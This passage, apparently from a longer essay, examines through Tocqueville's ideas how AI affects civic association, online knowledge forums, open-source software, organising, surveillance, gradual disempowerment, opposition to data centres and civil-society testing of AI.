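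Reddit, where people also talk about hobbies and their own lives, did not see a comparable decline. According to Pang and colleagues, earlier work by Burtch and colleagues found that even Reddit's programming forums held up better, and attributed this to stronger ties between members. This supports part of Schaeffer's case, since people seem more willing to leave a forum they visit for answers than one they visit for each other. But the number of posts can be misleading. Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026) note in *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* that newcomers to Reddit began posting more in forums on factual topics, where AI can help write the posts.

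Easy questions disappeared from Stack Overflow fastest. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) used AI to sort a sample of 54,600 questions about the programming language Python by difficulty. Basic questions fell from about 33 per cent of the total before ChatGPT's release to under 7 per cent three years after it, while advanced questions rose from 15 to 54 per cent. Because the total was shrinking, the number of advanced questions may have fallen as well. The fall in easy questions was concentrated in topics that programmers had already discussed at length, such as loops, where AI models had plenty of text to learn from.

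When beginners take easy questions to AI instead of asking them publicly, they get quicker answers and experts no longer have to repeat themselves. But a public answer also helps people who later search for it, and other users can correct it. Kim and colleagues point out that a private exchange with AI leaves no such record and nobody else checks it. This creates a collective action problem, because the person who asks AI gets all the benefit while everyone shares the harm of a thinner public archive.

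Kim and colleagues also followed different kinds of users for a year after ChatGPT appeared. People who had mostly asked questions began to ask fewer and answer more. Their answers became more like ChatGPT's, which suggests but does not prove that many had used it. Askers accepted a smaller share of these answers than before. Established experts wrote fewer answers, but askers accepted more of them. AI may therefore help newcomers contribute without giving them the skill or standing that members used to gain by contributing.

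### A model of open-source software

Open-source software is code that anyone may use and change, and most other software depends on it. Its maintainers, often individuals or small teams, release it in separate packages that programmers combine. In "vibe coding", a person describes a program in ordinary language and an AI agent builds it, choosing packages that the person may never hear about. Koren and colleagues use an economic model to study how this affects the supply of packages.

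1. A developer pays the cost of writing a package before knowing how good it will be.
2. Once the quality is clear, the developer decides whether to release the package. Releasing it means extra work on instructions and upkeep, so it is worthwhile only if enough people will use the package. Each user brings the developer some reward, such as reputation, job offers or paid work.
3. New developers enter until the reward they can expect only just covers the cost of writing a package. Existing packages lower that cost, because programmers build new software out of old.
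4. AI makes packages easier to use, which makes new software cheaper to write. But a share of users, *v*, now reach packages only through AI. They do not read the instructions, report faults or come across the developer's paid services.

The result depends on how much reward these AI users bring. Koren and colleagues assume that they bring none, so the average reward per user and the number of released packages both fall to (1 − *v*) of their old levels. If 70 per cent of users go through AI, both fall by 70 per cent, while writing software becomes about 12 per cent cheaper with the values the paper uses. Fewer people write packages, average quality drops, and by the paper's formulas, users end up more than a third worse off despite their better tools.

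The result can reverse if developers use AI but everyone else still deals with projects directly. The reward then stays the same while costs fall, so more people write packages and average quality rises. Koren and colleagues also calculate that if 70 per cent of users go through AI, those users would have to bring in at least 84 per cent as much as direct users do to keep as many developers as before. They propose that AI companies pay developers according to use, much as music-streaming services pay musicians.

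The assumption fits some projects well. Tailwind, a toolkit for designing web pages, is more popular than ever, but its creator says that visits to its documentation have fallen by about 40 per cent since early 2023 and revenue by close to 80 per cent. The assumption fits poorly when employers pay for the work. The paper cites an estimate that organisations contribute $7.7 billion a year to open-source software, mostly through their employees' working time. An engineer whose employer pays her to maintain a package loses little when fewer people read its documentation. The model also leaves out people who write code because they enjoy it or need it themselves. "Kills" is therefore too strong a word for open source as a whole, though maintainers who depend on their users' attention have good reason to worry.

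The model treats each project as a single decision-maker, so it leaves out the cooperation among contributors that would have interested Tocqueville. Someone who reports a fault may later fix one, and eventually help run the project. If AI agents deal with faults privately, fewer people may start by reporting them. AI can also waste existing volunteers' time. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, says about a fifth of the security reports he received in 2025 were AI-generated junk, and volunteers spent hours checking flaws that did not exist.

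## How AI changes organising against concentrated power

People who want the same thing have to find one another before they can act together. Tocqueville thought newspapers made this possible. He wrote that in an equal society, many people may want to join together but fail because each is lost in the crowd and cannot see the others. A newspaper can print an idea that each of them had separately and bring it to a thousand readers at once. They also need the newspaper to stay together afterwards, because they live far apart and have little time to meet. He concluded that newspapers and associations help create each other.

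A newspaper also lets each reader know that others have read the same page. Suppose four hundred households smell solvent from a nearby factory. If the local paper reports it, they learn that their neighbours have the same complaint. If each household asks an AI assistant instead, each may get sound advice on air filters and on how to complain, but none learns that 399 others have asked. Only the company that runs the assistant could notice the pattern. The assistant might still suggest knocking on neighbours' doors, and could write a leaflet. Private answers are therefore most likely to weaken associations where they replace a local paper or a public forum, as they have partly replaced Stack Overflow.

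In *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2025), the law professors Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions", such as the rule of law, universities and a free press. They think these institutions adapt because the people inside them work together, broaden one another's views and take the risk of challenging how things are done. AI, they argue, erodes expertise, cuts decision-making short and isolates people. For example, a young reporter who asks an AI instead of an older colleague may learn less about the trade, and the colleague gets no chance to object.

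Another law professor, Andrew Perlman, asks "relative to what?" in *A Response to "How AI Destroys Institutions"*. He thinks Hartzog and Silbey compare AI with courts, universities and newspapers as they ought to work, and so overstate the harm and miss some benefits. The choice of comparison matters for small associations too, because an AI-drafted objection to a planning application may be worse than a good lawyer's, but most residents' groups have no lawyer. Of the three charges, isolation has some experimental support, since ChatGPT users who gave up AI for two weeks saw slightly more of other people. This result falls far short of showing that AI will destroy courts or universities.

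### An invented planning dispute

AI could help associations by making campaigns cheaper. To see how much this would help, suppose a developer's project would cost each of 1,000 residents $50 in noise and traffic, or $50,000 in all. Stopping it takes $10,000 for a lawyer and a traffic study. If everyone pays $10, each resident saves $40. But a resident who keeps her $10 saves $50 if the others cover the full cost, and if too few others pay, her $10 achieves nothing. Either way, she does better by not paying, and if everyone reasons like this, the project goes ahead. This is a collective action problem of the kind the economist Mancur Olson analysed in 1965.

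Now suppose that AI does most of the research and drafting, and the cost falls to $2,000. An equal share is only $2, but each resident still gains by leaving the others to pay. However, fewer people have to resist that temptation. At $10,000, a group that pays the whole bill needs more than 200 members before each spends less than the $50 she saves. At $2,000 it needs more than 40, and 41 neighbours are much easier to find and to hold to their word. The temptation would disappear only if the cost fell below $50, because a single resident would then gain by paying the whole bill herself.

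The developer is one firm, so it has no such problem, and AI cuts its costs as well. Suppose residents who spent $10,000 on a campaign had a 50 per cent chance of winning $50,000, for an expected gain of $15,000 after costs. If AI cuts the cost of the campaign to $2,000, they need a 34 per cent chance to do equally well. But if the developer can now answer every objection overnight and their chance drops to 20 per cent, they can expect to gain only $8,000, which leaves them worse off than before despite the cheaper campaign.

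Officials may also stop taking letters seriously. Writing a letter used to take an evening, so a large number of letters showed that people cared, but AI can write a thousand in a few minutes. Mass fakery was already a problem before chatbots. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments sent to a federal regulator about internet rules in 2017 were fake. Officials who distrust letters may give more weight to things that are harder to fake, such as a full hall or an association with dues-paying members. AI could therefore give old-fashioned associations more influence and leave other kinds of campaigning with almost none.

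### Ballot initiatives and surveillance

In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, the political scientist David Altman (2026) expects something similar to happen to citizens' initiatives, which are laws that citizens themselves propose and vote on. He argues that AI will make initiatives cheaper and more frequent, because it can draft the law, direct the collection of signatures and tailor the arguments to each voter. He regards initiatives as "safety valves" that let discontent out before it becomes dangerous, but fears that AI will weaken the deliberation and the civil society groups that make them work.

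Altman imagines a European country in 2029 where hidden backers use AI to put mass deportation to a vote. The campaign gathers its signatures in days. Fake personas, including mothers and retired soldiers, argue for the measure in thousands of online forums, so voters think their neighbours already agree, and it passes with 58 per cent. The scenario is fiction, and similar campaigns might fail in practice, but it points to a real drawback of efficiency. When activists needed years to qualify a measure, they had to recruit volunteers, settle quarrels and persuade strangers. Tocqueville valued political associations for giving people this practice. Altman wants labels on AI-made content, independent audits and AI platforms run in the public interest. These measures might expose the fake personas, but they would not give citizens practice in organising.

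The economist Lionel Page is more hopeful about what citizens can do with AI. His *AI and democracy* (2026) describes an experiment with about 3,000 people in which those who used AI to research political questions became better at telling true claims from false ones. They gained about as much as people do from an ordinary internet search, so AI may add convenience more than knowledge. His other example is closer to Tocqueville because it involves an association. In 2016 a group of Brazilian activists built a program called Rosie to search the expense claims of members of parliament for suspicious items. The software did the tedious work, but it took an association to decide the work was worth doing and to publish the results.

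Page also describes how a state could use the same technology for surveillance. Near the end of East Germany, its secret police, the Stasi, had around 90,000 employees and 190,000 informants, together roughly one for every 60 inhabitants. Few governments could afford that, but AI could let a state assign an AI agent to every citizen to read messages, listen to conversations and report early signs of disloyalty. Page cites a study which found that local unrest in China increased government demand for facial recognition. This is evidence that officials want such tools for controlling dissent, but it does not show how well the tools work.

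Surveillance harms an association most before it forms, when a few people are still finding out whether they agree. A government that can identify them at that stage can act before they become an association with money and members, which Tocqueville thought very hard to crush. Easier research and drafting help a group only if its members dare to talk to one another. Page's hopeful scenario is plausible in a country with independent courts and a free press. Where a government can read everyone's messages without restraint, it probably gets most of the gains from easier organising.

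### From the state to AI companies

Tocqueville wrote mainly about the state. Companies differ from states because they cannot tax or imprison anyone, and their customers can leave. But he also saw a danger in private industry. In the chapter *That Aristocracy May Be Engendered by Manufactures*, he argued that the division of labour narrows the worker's mind, because he repeats one small task all day, and broadens the mind of the owner, who directs the whole. The two grow less alike until one seems born to obey and the other to command. Landed lords had been bound by law or custom to help their servants in distress, he wrote, whereas industrial owners impoverished their workers and then left public charity to support them.

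Tocqueville judged this aristocracy one of the harshest ever, but also one of the most limited and least dangerous. The owners had little in common with one another and no lasting hold over their workers. He still told the friends of democracy to watch it anxiously, because if permanent inequality ever returned, it would probably come through this aristocracy.

Advanced AI could remove some of the limits that reassured Tocqueville. A pin manufacturer had no say in what his workers read or whom they asked for advice, but a company with a popular AI assistant has some influence over both. A few such companies, or a government working closely with them, could hold concentrated AI power, meaning control of advanced AI and of what it makes possible. Tocqueville's argument would then partly apply to them, because isolated customers are as weak against a large company as isolated citizens are against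 a ministry, and customers cannot vote out the company's directors. McCord's preference for better tools over limits on power does not address this weakness, since a person made more capable by AI may still be unable to refuse the AI's owner anything. But as long as rival companies compete and a government can regulate them, customers have protections that the subjects of a single central power lack.

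### Institutions that no longer need people

An association can pressure a ruler or an employer partly because they need its members, much as kings once needed their lords. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) generalises this point. People influence institutions openly, by voting or choosing what to buy, but also without trying, because institutions depend on their work and cooperation. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and it needs most people to obey the law without being forced. This gives even a dictator some reason to keep people educated and reasonably content.

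Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could remove this dependence step by step, without anyone plotting to seize power.

1. Companies and governments replace workers with AI because rivals that do so get ahead.
2. Strikes lose force because an employer can carry on without the strikers.
3. Tax revenue comes increasingly from AI profits, so governments have less reason to invest in their citizens or listen to them.
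4. Automated police and armies do not refuse orders, and AI surveillance helps the state stop protests before they grow.
5. Elections continue, but governments lose little by ignoring what voters want.

The nearest thing to evidence comes from "rentier states", which are funded by oil or similar income instead of taxes. Kulveit and colleagues say such states can act more independently of their citizens. The comparison is useful but not conclusive, because Norway was a democracy with strong unions before it found oil and has remained one. Institutions that people build while they still have leverage may last after they lose it.

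*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply published online, accepts that wages may vanish but denies that humans as a whole would lose control. It argues that income would then flow to the owners of capital, who are human, and that governments could tax any income AI systems earned for themselves. The leaders of the main countries and AI companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them, and would be few enough to reach an agreement. On this view, the real risks are the more familiar ones that AI is misaligned, meaning that it does not reliably pursue what people want, or that a small group of humans ends up with most of the power. The reply guesses that every human losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

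The reply is persuasive about whether presidents and chief executives would lose control, but it offers little reassurance about everyone else. Its author agrees that states may stop caring about citizens whose labour has no value, and Tocqueville's question was about those citizens. The reply also suggests leaving much of the problem until later, because it would develop slowly and people could respond as it appeared. This assumes that they could still make anyone listen, so waiting is a poor plan if their leverage shrinks as fast as the problem grows.

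### What organised opposition has achieved

The Hollywood writers' strike of 2023 shows what a union can win while employers still need its members. About 11,500 film and television writers in the Writers Guild of America stopped work for 148 days, partly over AI. Under the contract that ended the strike, studios could not make writers use AI and had to tell writers when material they gave them was AI-generated. They also could not treat AI-written text as source material, which would have reduced a writer's credit and pay. The contract did not ban studios from using AI altogether. The Guild could stay on strike for five months because it already had members, elected leaders and a strike fund. The studios also had no good substitute for writers, so the case fits the claim in *Gradual Disempowerment* but cannot show what happens once a substitute exists.

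Opponents of data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI, have a different kind of leverage, because a data centre needs land, water, electricity and usually a local permit, however few people work in it. Data Center Watch, a research project of the AI company 10a Labs, counted 396 active opposition groups in the United States at the end of 2025 and 833 by the end of March 2026 (Fortune, 2026). The rapid growth had almost stopped by its next count, which TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reported as 843, with groups in every state except Hawaii.

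| Period in 2026 | Projects affected | Estimated value | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | at least 75 blocked or delayed | $130 billion | Data Center Watch |
| April–June | 45 blocked or delayed | $68 billion | Data Center Watch |
| July–September | 16 cancelled | $64 billion | Relae |

The last row leaves out delays, so it is not directly comparable with the earlier rows. Relae counted only seven cancellations in the same quarter of 2025. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that local governments formally refused seven of the 16 projects and stopped four more with zoning bans, while developers withdrew the other five.

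These totals probably exaggerate what the groups achieved themselves. Exponent (2025), an engineering consultancy, noted that permit procedures or changes in regulation had caused many of the delays listed in an earlier Data Center Watch report. Some of the projects that report listed as blocked had faced no opposition from local groups, and some developers had proposed similar projects nearby.

In November 2026, voters in 13 states decided directly on data centre measures, and data centres lost almost everywhere, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot — and They Lost Everywhere* by Ruddock (2026), who writes for the advocacy group Free Press. Gearino (2026) reports in *How Data Center Opponents Won the Election* that Ohio was the centre of the movement, and that a bipartisan group called Conserve Ohio supported campaigns in ten of the state's cities and villages. Some places have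 acted before any developer arrived. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) lists Harpersville, Alabama, which paused data centres for six months without having received a proposal, and a county in Arkansas that has banned them through 2031 because water is short.

Local opposition to data centres resembles Tocqueville's example of the planned road, in which a man takes an interest in public affairs because a road is to be built past his land. But residents mostly object to electricity bills, water use and noise. Their opposition can slow an AI company's growth or push it elsewhere without giving them a say in how the company uses the AI it already has.

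It is also unclear how many opponents of data centres have joined a group. Fortune reported that only 8 per cent of Americans who oppose data centres live near one, and people can oppose them from a distance without joining anything. A petition against one project in Tennessee drew more than 500,000 signatures in a few months, five times the number of people who took the temperance pledge Tocqueville described, but signers only had to fill in a form. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argued in *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017) that online tools let protesters fill a square without first building an organisation, so they often struggle to negotiate or change tactics afterwards. AI could extend this problem by also writing the speeches and planning the route.

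A count of groups leaves out how many members each has, whether they meet, and whether they continue after the project they oppose is dropped. Some will dissolve as soon as they win, but their members may use what they learned in another dispute. Data Center Watch's account of early 2026 describes an "opposition playbook" that communities now share, which resembles what Tocqueville meant by the art of association. A national campaign with paid staff and a mailing list could keep attention on the issue for longer, but its members would get little practice in running anything, a weakness Skocpol found in professional advocacy groups.

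### Testing AI as a civic activity

Residents can judge a building plan for themselves more easily than they can judge an AI system. In *Why Tocqueville Would Embrace AI Benchmarking* (2025), Jensen and Reynolds, who work with the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, propose that civil society groups help to evaluate AI. They want independent groups to build benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks for comparing AI systems, for particular uses. They regard this work as a modern form of association.

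Jensen and Reynolds illustrate the need for independent testing with a hypothetical military analyst whose AI adviser recommends using force in a border crisis. She suspects the advice is wrong, but she does not know how the system's makers trained it, and her superiors want an answer. An independent test could have shown beforehand whether the system tends to escalate. CSIS researchers have already run such tests and found that AI models differ in how readily they choose escalation. To keep testers independent, Jensen and Reynolds want private foundations to pay for much of the work. They also ask Congress to fund nonprofits and universities, hold regular hearings on the results and consider legal incentives for companies to cooperate.

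The proposal would give the public better information about AI, which associations need in order to challenge a company's claims. It is less clear whether it would create associations in Tocqueville's sense. When Reynolds restated the idea in CSIS's *Toward Reliable AI, from the Bottom Up*, his examples of civil society organisations were universities and think tanks, which are staffed by experts rather than joined by ordinary people. Testers also cannot make a company fix what they find. The Collective Intelligence Project, which brings public input into AI evaluation, concedes in *Democracy and AI* that "usable leverage remains limited".

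Membership groups could also take part. A tenants' union, for example, could test whether AI assistants give correct advice about evictions. Its members would know which questions frightened tenants ask. If the answers were bad, the union could warn tenants and take the results to the company or a legislator.
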